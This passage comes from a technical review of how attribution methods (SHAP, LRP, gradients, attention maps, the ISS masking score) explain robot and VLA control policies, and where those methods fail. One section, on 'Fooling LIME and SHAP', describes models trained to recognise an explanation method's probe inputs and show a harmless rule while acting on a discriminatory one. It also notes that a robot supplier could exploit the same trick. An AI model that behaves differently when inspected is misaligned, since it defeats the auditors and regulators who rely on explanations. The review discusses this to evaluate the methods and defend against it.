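The averages do not show how the shares changed during a movement. In all four tasks, the image had a high share of the relevance at the start, but as the arm moved, the image's share fell and the joint positions' share rose steeply.

Kim and Choi attribute this to the information each input contains. At the start, the joint angles don't indicate where the target is, so the policy has to find it in the image. The training method, guided policy search, strengthens the effect. It first computes a good trajectory for each training condition, then trains the network to reproduce these trajectories. The simulated tasks had only four training conditions. Once the arm is moving, its joint angles indicate which learned trajectory it is on, and the policy can complete the movement largely from those angles.

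That would be a shortcut if the target could move, so Kim and Choi moved it mid-movement to a random place between the training positions. The joint positions' share of the attribution dropped suddenly, while the shares of the image and the velocity readings rose. The joint positions' share recovered after several time steps. The scores changed as expected under the explanation, which makes this test more informative than the averages. A closed-loop test would go further by hiding the image after the target moves and checking whether the arm still goes to the old place.

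The velocity results are harder to interpret because the score is a slope times a reading. If the slope stays at 0.5, a joint scores 0.5 when it turns at 1.0 radian per second and 0.05 when it turns at 0.1 radians per second. Kim and Choi conclude that velocity guides the large movements early on and position guides the fine ones near the target, because the velocity score peaks early and falls as the arm approaches. An arm that slows down near its target would produce the same fall even if the policy used velocity in the same way throughout. The rise after the target moved could also reflect the arm speeding up again.

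### High relevance on the desk and the background

Saliency maps for the same policies showed high relevance in parts of the image that seem useless for the task. In simulated reaching, two such points were at the top and bottom right, away from the target. In peg insertion, one was on top of the desk. In door opening, such points scored higher than the others. The real Baxter robot's policy also responded to areas at the top right and bottom of the image. The seemingly irrelevant points became more prominent as the tasks became more complex.

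The arms succeeded at all the tasks anyway. Kim and Choi infer that a policy can succeed without using the relevant parts of an image. Another possibility is that some of these points act as constants. A feature point that stays on the corner of a desk gives the network the same coordinates in every image, and the network can use them as a bias. The attribution methods multiply by the input value, so they still assign relevance to such a constant. Alternatively, the point may shift slightly when the arm passes in front of the desk, and the policy could be using that shift to track the arm. The maps look the same in both cases, but covering the desk corner or moving the desk would help distinguish them.

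These networks each learned one task and are far smaller than current VLAs, but a similar pattern has appeared in one VLA. *STAR* (2026) computed how strongly small changes in each pixel would alter the VLA's actions. The effect was often weak for pixels on the object that the robot had to handle, or spread over the robot and the background. This method uses the plain gradient, so a constant part of the image gets no attribution merely for being present. The result shows that small changes in the background could alter the actions, but not whether they would make the robot fail.

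### Drones and a simulated lander

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) applied SHAP to a drone's navigation policy over 20 flights, totaling 2,858 time steps, and ranked the inputs separately for each command. Features from the camera image contributed most to the commands for horizontal and vertical speed. Among the other inputs, the drone's current horizontal speed and its distance from the goal contributed most to the horizontal speed command, and the angle between its heading and the goal contributed most to the turning command.

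The signs of the scores also make sense. A larger angle to the goal raised the turning command and a higher turning speed lowered it, as in a controller that turns towards the goal and slows its turn to avoid overshooting. A single ranking for all commands would have hidden that different commands depend on different sensors.

A more recent drone study builds the ranking into the policy. *Interpretable group gated priority traces for scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through a model of Manhattan with changing winds. The policy receives 16 numbers in seven groups, including wind, velocity and the distance to the nearest obstacle. At each step, a small network assigns every group a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the group's signal. The gates' average shares were almost equal, ranging from 12.45% for velocity to 15.44% for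 information about the goal, where exactly equal shares would be 14.29%. The gates for wind and obstacle distance were strongly correlated (0.947).

A gate's value does not reliably show how much its input group drives the actions, although it is easy to read during a flight. If training halved a gate and doubled the weights that follow it, the drone would fly the same way. The unscaled inputs also reach the control layers by a second route, so even a group with a gate of zero could affect how the drone flies. One of the seven groups holds two mission preferences that stay constant throughout a flight, and its share was also at least 12.45%. The low share for velocity is therefore not evidence that the drone could fly without it. With the gates, the policy also needed about 12,000 training episodes to reach a stable success rate, instead of 7,000.

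*ReShap* (2026) computed Shapley values for policies trained with three different algorithms on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently. The policies read eight numbers, and vertical velocity had the most influence under all three algorithms. Altitude ranked second under two of them, and horizontal position ranked second under the third. The task and the inputs were the same each time, so the difference comes from what each policy learned. An engineer could be fairly confident that these landers rely most on descent speed, but would need to compute Shapley values for the particular policy on board to know which input ranks second.

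## Controlled tests of the attribution methods

The measurements on walking robots and arms rely on the assumption that an attribution method responds to what the policy has learned. Researchers can test this by deliberately changing, for example, the network's weights or the scene, and checking whether the scores change as they should. Most of these tests used image classifiers or video games, so a failure they found is relevant to robots only if its cause would also be present in a robot policy.

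### Randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network's saliency maps depend on what it has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps barely change in these tests, they can't help an engineer debug the model.

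The plain gradient and GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using gradients at the last convolutional layer, both changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several stages of randomisation, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became random almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, and the correlation between the signed rankings fell to about zero. Adebayo and colleagues explain that both methods multiply something like a gradient by the input, so the outline comes from the photograph itself.

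The same thing can happen with joint readings. Suppose a knee reads 2.0 radians and an ankle 0.1, and an untrained network gives each a random slope from the same normal distribution. Gradient times input then ranks the knee first about 97% of the time. The knee readings of Yu and colleagues' walking robot never came close to the zero baseline, which may have raised their scores in the same way. Computing attributions for an untrained copy of the policy would show how much of the joint positions' lead comes from the size of the readings.

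### Why some rules ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested a wider set of methods that use modified rules to send relevance backwards through the network, including guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and LRP. All of them except Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT produced maps that did not depend on the weights of the later layers.

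The cause is a kind of averaging. Many of these rules pass on only positive relevance, so each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in positive shares. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and the second unit passes on 50% to each. The table follows the share that reaches the first unit when all the relevance starts at one of the two units at the top:

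| Layers passed | Relevance starts at the first unit | Relevance starts at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 62.0% |

However the layers above divide their relevance between the two units, the scores three layers down are about 62% and 38%. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose output always points in the same direction. This argument doesn't apply to DeepLIFT or the basic LRP rule, because both also pass on negative values, which can keep differences in the starting point from averaging out.

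The later layers of a robot policy usually determine how it uses the information that earlier layers extract. Kim and Choi checked their results for robot arms by comparing three methods, including deep Taylor decomposition and guided backpropagation, and took agreement as support. If these two methods both average out the effect of the later layers, they can agree and still be wrong about the policy. The later layers of the arm policies also combine the camera's feature points with the joint readings, so the flaw could distort the split between camera and joints. The networks are small, so the averaging may be far from complete. Randomising the layers after the two inputs are combined and recomputing the split would help to settle this. If the image's share was 20% before randomisation and stayed at 20% afterwards, it would be weak evidence of what the policy had learned.

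### Disputes about the randomisation test

A method can pass the randomization test without being accurate. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise gets excellent scores in it. The test usually compares two maps by structural similarity, which depends on how the maps vary together in each small patch. Two maps of unrelated noise don't vary together, so they count as very different, which is the desired result. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which partly explains why the plain gradient does so well.

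A faithful map should also stay partly the same when some of a network's layers are randomised. If the early layers of a walking policy don't respond to foot contact, foot contact can't affect the command whatever the later layers do, so its score should be zero both before and after the later layers are randomised. Many image networks also have connections that skip layers, so the output can stay much the same when one layer is randomised. Binder and colleagues found this in a widely used network, where the output scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated.

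They then tested the methods differently, by replacing parts of each image with a blurred copy and checking whether blurring the highest-scoring parts changed the output most. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the randomisation test's result.

These results are compatible if a map can locate the information a network uses without showing how the network uses it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes roughly this account, arguing that maps from modified backpropagation represent the input information used in a decision rather than scores of the inputs. On a robot, such a map might correctly show that the policy uses the cup's handle, but it couldn't show whether the handle made the policy move the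 arm left or right, and it couldn't rank the camera against the joint sensors.

The results of these tests also depend on the task. When a photograph contains only one object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put a digit and a shape in the same image and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this test. A robot version could use two policies trained in the same scene, one to pick up a cup and the other to pick up a bowl.

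*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* confirms that methods that modify backpropagation ignore the weights of higher layers. The attribution methods it tested could reveal that a classifier relied on the background, but they could not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples. In a test with people, participants failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

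### Claims about Atari agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers on agents that play video games. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, for example by describing an agent that prepares for a race when it sees the colours of dawn. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

To check such claims, they trained agents on two Atari games and tested three hypotheses, using a version of the games whose state they could edit. Editing the state, unlike masking pixels, makes the game draw a normal picture of the new situation. They used three kinds of map, based on the gradient, on blurring small regions, and on masking whole objects.

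The first hypothesis concerned Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The saliency maps highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at such tunnels. If so, a tunnel should remain salient wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks left, the saliency at the tunnel weakened, and when they shifted them right, it strengthened. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

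The other two hypotheses concerned Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent may have used the score to guide its route. To test this, the researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or set it to random numbers, with 50 runs for each condition. Every change affected the agent's rewards, often because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the unmodified game. To test the last hypothesis, that the agent watches enemies that come close, the researchers moved salient enemies nearer or farther away and measured their saliency again.

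| Type of map | Correlation between change in reward and change in the score's saliency | Correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency when moved |
|---|---|---|
| Object masking | 0.04 to 0.27 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blurring | −0.10 to −0.02 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.26 to 0.29 | 0 |

In the blurring maps, nearer enemies were slightly more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32. This relationship mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies to control their distance. Observations of ordinary play alone would have given the hypothesis some support.

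The study is stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. In Breakout, the agent may use the tunnel in one place and not in another. If so, the maps were right and the description "aims at tunnels" was too general. In Amidar, the maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but not how much a wrong score would reduce its performance. An engineer faces the same problem when a map highlights a cup in a wrist camera's image, and has reason to move the cup and see what the arm does.

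### When the removal method decides the winner

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested five methods that alter parts of an image and record the change in the output. The tests used agents trained on four games, with 1,000 states from each game. In the weight-randomisation test, most of the maps changed as they should. The exception was a method that blurs small circles of the image and adds up the effects on all possible actions. Its maps depended little on the output layer, which most directly influences the agent's choice. Measuring only the effect on the chosen action greatly reduced the problem.

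Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test, which starts from a completely altered image, restores the pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and measures how quickly the agent's output recovers. The agents estimate the future reward for each action. This estimate combines how good the situation is with how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives, so the researchers scored the two separately.

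No method did well on everything. Methods that captured the value of the situation were often poor at explaining the choice of action, and scores also depended on what replaced the missing pixels. In Pac-Man, maps made by covering patches in black scored 3.08 on the value of the situation when the test also used black pixels, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the test used random colours, the same maps scored 0.54, below the 0.85 for random maps. Covering the patches in grey instead raised the score on random colours to 2.98, but lowered the score on black to about that of random maps. The researchers had tried 4,918 parameter combinations to find settings that worked for both.

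A black patch in these games resembles the background, so it effectively deletes an object, while random colours add something the agent has never seen. The two tests therefore measure sensitivity to different events, and an engineer has to decide which one matters. On a robot, a dead camera might produce black images and a faulty cable might produce noise. Sarpong and Commey list completeness as another measure of faithfulness, but integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy it by design.

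### SHAP on six simulated control tasks

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant test for robots in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies for a lunar lander and five simulated robots that have to move forward as fast as possible. Each policy takes 8 to 27 numbers as input and outputs two to eight continuous commands.

They first tested how much background data KernelSHAP needs to fill in absent readings. They recorded ten episodes per task, reduced this pool to between 1 and 100 states, and computed scores for 1,000 other states. To measure the error, they compared these scores with scores computed from 1,000 background states and divided the difference by the spread of each command.

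With randomly picked background states, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, so four times as many states halved it, as is usual for an average over independent samples. The tests also used clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar states and uses the centre of each group as a background state. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the fitted error with 100 background states is about 0.05 with random picks and 0.014 with clusters. On Ant, the four-legged robot with the most inputs, clustering roughly halved the error for every number of background states tested.

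Clustering works better than random selection because the cluster centres represent the whole pool more evenly. Five states picked at random might all come from the same part of a stride, while five clusters are likely to cover different parts. Clustering took seconds or minutes, while computing the scores took up to several hours. According to Engelhardt and colleagues, five background states are enough to keep the error well below the normal variation in the scores.

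This result concerns only precision, because the reference scores also used marginal filling and the comparison therefore can't detect errors that come from combining readings that never occur together. Cluster centres can add impossible states of their own, because each centre is an average. For example, averaging a gravity vector pointing left with one pointing right gives a vector shorter than either, which no posture produces.

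### Importance compared with lost return

The researchers then tested whether SHAP importance predicts how much worse the robot performs without an input. For each input, they averaged the absolute SHAP values over 1,000 states, divided by the spread of each command so that large commands would not dominate, and averaged the results over the commands. They then hid the input's readings from the policy by fixing it at its average value, and ran 100 closed-loop episodes.

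If the scores predict the loss, blinding a more important input should leave a lower return, so the correlation should be close to −1:

| Task | Inputs | Correlation | Share of the variation in return explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 | 83% |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 | 0.1% |

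In five of the six tasks, importance tracked the loss, but only loosely in the larger tasks. Many inputs with low scores had larger losses than inputs with higher scores. In videos of these cases, the robot fell over, or the episode ended early because the robot left the range of states that the simulator permits. An input can contribute little to the average command and still be necessary to keep the robot upright.

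Hopper is the extreme case. Losing any one input cut its returns by almost the same large amount, so there was almost no true ranking for the scores to match. The failure is still serious for someone choosing sensors, because the scores varied widely and the low ones made some inputs look expendable. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that importance scores fail more often for robots that can fall irreversibly than for stable ones such as Swimmer. SHAP's difficulty with interactions between inputs may also contribute.

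When Hopper policies were retrained without each input in turn, most reached returns of around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the full policy. Returns fell further when any one of three particular inputs was left out. The original policy needed every input, but a policy retrained without one could usually still perform the task well. The SHAP scores predicted neither result.

When the researchers hid several inputs at once, performance often broke down completely, even if each input had made little difference alone. An engineer therefore can't safely remove several low-ranked sensors based on single-input tests. Average returns can also hide large differences between episodes. Without the angle of its front tip, Swimmer did very well in some episodes and came to a standstill in others. The policy still received the tip's turning speed, but that speed is zero at both ends of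 the swing, which left the policy without information about which side the tip was on.

Engelhardt and colleagues also caution that a sudden jump in a score over time need not mean that the policy has started using that sensor reading differently. On Swimmer, the score of one velocity reading swings from strongly positive to strongly negative within a few time steps. The scores must add up to the difference between the current command and the average command, so when the command jumps, at least some scores must jump too. The same pattern appears with a policy that always sets the command to 0.8 times a velocity. If the velocity averages zero and goes from 1 to −1, its score goes from 0.8 to −0.8, although the policy uses it the same way throughout.

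### Methods that disagree and models built to deceive

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared popular attribution methods on models for tabular, text and image data. The methods often disagreed about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Data scientists interviewed for the study often encountered such disagreements, and most had no principled way to resolve them.

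How much two attribution methods appear to disagree depends on the measure used. Suppose one method ranks a robot's top three channels as gravity, joint positions and velocity, and another ranks them as joint positions, gravity and foot contact. The lists share two of three channels but have none in the same position. Counting shared channels is enough for drawing up a short list of sensors, but the order matters if the engineer can afford only one.

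Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. KernelSHAP and causal SHAP, for example, gave different but compatible rankings for the arm that moves a lever. Choosing between such rankings requires first deciding which question to ask, then running a test that answers it.

Developers can also design a model to mislead an attribution method. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input. Both methods query the model being explained on artificial inputs that often look unlike real data, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise these inputs. Their model made discriminatory decisions on real cases but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector recognised an artificial input. The explanations therefore described mainly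 the harmless rule.

The experiments used tables of data about people, such as credit records, but a robot policy would have the same weakness, because a detector could easily learn to recognise the impossible postures that marginal filling creates. A supplier might have a motive to exploit this if a customer or regulator had forbidden the policy to use a particular sensor. Re-running the robot with that sensor physically disconnected would be harder to cheat, since the policy would have to perform the task without it.

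### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning researchers have since mostly accepted these criticisms and added checks on the scores. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up saliency over whole objects or sensor channels and track the totals through training. They use the same inputs throughout, so any change in the totals must come from the network's weights. This rules out the edge-detector problem in its simplest form, because an edge detector's output for those inputs would never change.

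The researchers used LRP for the main results and repeated the key ones with two gradient methods and a method that alters the image. They argue that saliency alone can't establish that a policy uses a feature, so they also compared the scores with behaviour, for instance by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout. In another case, a policy controlled a simulated, muscle-driven human body and received both vision and proprioception. The scores revealed that the policy had overfitted to redundant sensory channels, which its task performance had not shown. This supports using attribution to find suspicious reliance on a sensor, as long as a behavioural test follows.

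*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests whether explanations help a language model predict what a policy will do in a state the model hasn't seen. It uses three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game, each with a different reward: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The system that writes the explanations can use SHAP to gather evidence but not to verify claims, because the benchmark's designers regard SHAP scores as potentially noisy. To verify a claim, it has to edit the state or find a changed state that leads to a different decision, and then run the policy. The restriction on SHAP is a design decision, so it isn't evidence of how large SHAP's error is.

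*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP directly, though outside reinforcement learning. It scored 116 internal features of a language model, then changed each feature and measured the effect. The size of the scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects, at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. The sign of the scores did not predict the direction of the effects. The linear classifier's own weights predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

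In the linear case, the sign of a SHAP score doesn't reliably show direction because it depends on both the weight and whether the input is above or below its average. A negative weight and a below-average reading give a positive score, even though raising the reading would lower the output. Integrated gradients gave the same results as SHAP for the linear classifier, so they predicted direction no better. To find out which way a command will move after a sensor drifts, an engineer should therefore change the reading and run the policy, as the impossibility theorems also suggest.

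### Which failures have appeared on robots

Among the studies discussed so far, the evidence is uneven:

| Failure | Robot control | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Scores hardly depend on later layers | Not shown | Image classifiers; one method on Atari agents |
| A plausible story about a map fails when the scene changes | Not shown | Atari agents |
| The best method depends on how the test removes pixels | Not shown | Atari agents |
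| An input with a low score proves vital during a run | Simulated robots, above all Hopper | – |
| Methods rank the same inputs differently | A real arm moving a lever | Tables, text and images |
| A model deceives the attribution method | Not shown | Tables |

The first failure is likely to carry over to deep robot networks that use the same propagation rules, because the averaging depends on the rule and the number of layers, not on what the output means. The Atari results are harder to transfer because those agents choose among a few buttons and see flat, simple pictures, while a robot's camera image changes continuously and its policy may also use joint readings. The Hopper result comes from a simulated robot that can fall, so it applies most directly to walking robots. An arm bolted to a table can often recover from a bad command, and tests on arms are needed to show whether importance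 scores predict their failures better.

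## Masking parts of the camera image at a single decision

Testing whether part of the camera image affected a VLA's action requires changing the image and running the policy again. Attention weights are the easiest image map to get, because the model computes them anyway. They look like a record of what the robot was looking at when it chose the action, but they can't replace this test.

### What attention weights measure

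A VLA cuts each camera image into patches and converts each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. As the network builds an action, it updates the action's tokens with information from the image tokens. At each update, the network gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then multiplies each token's value vector, which contains the information to be passed on, by the token's weight and adds up the results.

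Attention weights are convenient as attributions because they are never negative, cover every patch and require no extra runs. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents maps in which wall tiles and countertops get very little attention, and concludes that its policy has "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Showing immunity would require adding distractors and checking whether the actions change. *ARC* (2026) also compares attention maps of robot policies, but treats attention as a diagnostic, not as proof that the action depends on what the model attends to.

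A patch with a high attention weight can still add little to the output, because its contribution also depends on its value vector. For example, a patch of wall with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.06, while a cup with a weight of 0.4 and a value of 2.0 adds 0.8. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found patches like this wall, called sinks, in models that answer questions about images. The sinks were mostly in the background and got high attention whichever word the model was processing. Blocking attention to them hardly affected the answers, while blocking the same number of random patches made the answers much worse.

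Sinks may exist because the weights have to add up to 1, so unneeded attention must go somewhere. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that sink patches have unusually small value vectors. In one example, the sink patches held 0.053 of the attention, and removing them shifted 0.051 to sink tokens in the text prompt.

These models didn't control robots, but Kang and colleagues trace the sinks to the underlying language models, and VLAs start from similar ones. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured attention from action tokens to image patches in π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. In ten long simulated tasks, 63% of that attention fell on the robot and the relevant objects. The other 37% could be on sinks, useful cues from the scene or shortcuts, and the attention weights alone aren't enough to tell which. Tokens also exchange information as they pass through the network,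 so the token for a patch of table may carry information about the cup next to it.

Researchers had already debated whether attention explains the predictions of language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found that the alternative weights did poorly in a simple diagnostic test, so their existence doesn't make the learned weights useless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to measure the importance of each input when other methods are designed for that. The same objection applies to using attention to find which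 inputs drove a robot's action.

### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, measure the effect of image regions by blurring them. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) adapts a random-masking method for image classifiers. For one decision, it works as follows:

1. The program runs the policy on the unaltered images and records the action a*.
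2. It makes a blurred copy of each image.
3. It draws a random mask on a grid of 7 by 7 cells and enlarges it to the size of the image. Each cell is either kept or hidden.
4. It combines the original image in the kept cells with the blurred copy in the hidden ones, runs the policy and records the new action aₖ.
5. It computes the squared difference between aₖ and a*.
6. After 100 masks, it scores each point in the image by the average squared difference over the masks that hid it.

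In symbols, where mₖ(x) is 1 if mask k keeps point x and 0 if it hides it:

ISS(x) = 1 / [ N(1 − p) ] × Σₖ ‖aₖ − a*‖² × (1 − mₖ(x))

N is the number of masks and p is the probability of keeping a cell. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.3, so a typical mask blurs about 34 of the 49 cells. In their parameter search, they call 0.3 a masking ratio, which would mean blurring only about 15 cells, so anyone repeating the method should check which definition applies.

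Hiding many cells at once can reveal redundant cues because some masks blur all of those cues together. Removing one input at a time misses them. But masking many cells also gives irrelevant regions positive scores. Suppose blurring the cup changes the action by 1.0 in squared distance and blurring the wall doesn't change it. The cup scores 1.0, but the wall scores 0.7 because 70% of the masks that hide the wall also hide the cup. With 100 masks, chance typically shifts the wall's score by another 0.07. Zhang and colleagues point out that this offset doesn't affect the ranking of regions, so only the order of the scores is meaningful.

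One explanation takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for one action. The robot queries its policy 2.5 times a second, so the method is too slow to explain each decision as it happens, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the score for analysing recordings. The method uses 100 runs per decision, whereas hiding every patch separately would take 768 for three cameras.

The settings of 100 masks and p = 0.3 were chosen because this combination changed the actions least. That criterion doesn't measure the accuracy of the scores, and averaging over more masks should make them more precise. A better check would be whether the same regions rank highest with a new set of masks.

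### How much of the score falls on the background

To turn a map into a single number, Zhang and colleagues divide each image into three regions: the robot's arm and gripper, the objects and surfaces the task needs, and a "nuisance" region containing everything else, such as walls, reflections and distractor objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of the top-scoring points, usually the top 10%, that lie in the nuisance region.

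The ratio depends on how much background a camera sees. A random map of an image that is 60% wall would have a ratio of about 0.6. When π0.5 closed a jar under four kinds of image disturbance, the ratio was 0.02 to 0.15 for the wrist camera and 0.24 to 0.56 for the front camera. The wrist camera is close to the gripper and the jar, so part of this gap may come from the camera's view rather than the policy.

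Zhang and colleagues also give a second formula, the background's share of the total score, which can produce a very different result. If the cup in the earlier example covers 5% of the image and the wall covers the rest, none of the top 5% of points are on the wall, but the wall has 93% of the total score.

The ratio also assumes that a good policy never needs the background. Simulators can label the regions exactly, but a real robot needs a segmentation model to find them, and that model's errors make the ratio less accurate.

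### Does the ratio predict failure?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and on 23 new ones. They ran every task 25 times with each of five random seeds. Across all task-seed pairs, the correlation between the Nuisance Mass Ratio and the success rate was −0.77, so policies tended to fail more often on tasks where the background strongly affected their actions. They tried five cutoffs between 1% and 20% and highlighted 10% because it gave the strongest correlation, which makes the result look slightly better than it would have with a cutoff fixed in advance.

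Pooling familiar and new tasks may account for some of the correlation. The policy succeeded in 59% of runs on familiar tasks and 24% on new ones. If new tasks also have higher ratios, the two groups together will show a negative correlation even if the ratio is unrelated to success within either group.

Pooling familiar and new tasks cannot fully explain the correlation of −0.77 between the ratio and success. In the published success rates, whether a task is familiar or new accounts for about 24% of the variation between tasks. If the ratio were unrelated to success within each group, the pooled correlation could therefore be no stronger than about −0.5 (−√0.24). The ratio must also be correlated with success among familiar tasks, new tasks or both.

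Other differences between tasks could still be responsible. The policy never succeeded at three familiar tasks: putting a ring on a peg, placing cups on a holder and fitting shapes into a sorter. All three need precise placement, and if their objects are also small, the background fills more of the image. A policy that hasn't learned a task may also react to everything in view, in which case its sensitivity to the background would be a symptom of the failure, not its cause. The five seeds add little independent evidence, because most familiar tasks had nearly the same success rate with every seed.

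### A fidelity test that favours the score

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the maps follow the policy's behaviour. In 1,000 episodes, they altered the background by adding texture, warping it or blurring patches. They then correlated the change in each map with the change in the action. They compared ISS with attention and with token norm, the length of each patch's list of numbers. Each column of the table is one of the three kinds of alteration:

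| Map | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Token norm | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The test favours ISS because ISS is an average of squared changes in the action, the same quantity the test uses to measure behaviour. Neither of the other maps contains any information about the action. The patch alteration also hides regions the way ISS does, with the same grid, blur and probability.

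The comparison also uses an unusually weak attention map. The map shows which image patches the other patches attend to in the last layer of the vision encoder. The model has not yet combined the image with the instruction or computed an action at that point, so the map would be the same whether the robot had to pick up the cup or the bowl. The attention from action tokens that Shi and colleagues measured would have been a fairer comparison.

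The test also doesn't show whether the top-scoring regions are the ones that change the action. An experimenter could check this by replacing them with something other than blur and comparing the change in the action with the change from replacing random regions of the same size.

In a separate test, the researchers added noise to the background, and the ISS maps hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.995 compared with 0.959 for attention. But they had first selected the 5% of episodes in which noise changed the action least, so they could expect stable maps. Token norm was even more stable, at 0.999, although it had the lowest correlations in the fidelity test.

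### Several good actions

The score can also mislead when several actions are equally good. For example, a policy might steer around a post by turning 30 degrees left or right equally often. If an experimenter runs that policy twice on the same unmasked image, the two actions differ by 60 degrees in half of the pairs, so the average squared difference is 1,800 squared degrees.

Comparing average actions has the opposite problem. If blurring the post makes the policy always drive straight ahead, the average action doesn't change and the post scores zero, although the robot now hits it.

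Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their derivation starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a whole distribution of actions changes. For a bell-shaped distribution with a fixed spread, the divergence is the squared change in the average action divided by 2σ², where σ² is the variance. This justifies using the squared difference when the policy has one dominant way of acting. However, π0.5 uses flow matching, which gradually transforms random noise into actions, so its actions don't have to follow such a distribution. The score is therefore most trustworthy in the middle of a motion, such as lowering a peg into a hole, and least trustworthy where the robot chooses between routes or objects.

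### Blur hides some cues and leaves others

A blurred red block is still a red patch in roughly the right place. Blurring therefore tests whether the policy needs fine detail more than whether it needs to know where the block is. Shi and colleagues show how much the filling matters. They hid regions throughout whole runs of π0.5 and recorded the loss in success, in percentage points, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks:

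| Hidden region | Filled with background colour | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76 | 46 | 29 |
| Whole robot | 56 | 14 | 19 |
| Gripper | 53 | 7 | 12 |
| Background | – | 25 | 8 |

The target object ranks first with every filling, so that result is solid. The background ranks second with black filling but last with a mosaic. Blackening the gripper may do so little harm because its outline remains. Of these fillings, the mosaic is most like blur, so an ISS map may understate how much the policy depends on the background's general layout.

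The 25-point loss means either that π0.5 uses the background to do these tasks or that the black filling disrupts the policy. If π0.5 does use the background, some of what the Nuisance Mass Ratio counts as error is helping the robot succeed, at least as long as the scene stays the same.

### Explaining a failure in simulation

Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025), in *Beyond performance*, used image maps to explain why a policy failed. They wanted to adapt Octo, a general-purpose robot model trained on real-world demonstrations, to industrial simulation. They kept Octo's image and language processing and used reinforcement learning on simple table-top tasks to train only the part that outputs actions. The policy performed poorly even though the tasks and images differed little from those in Octo's training data.

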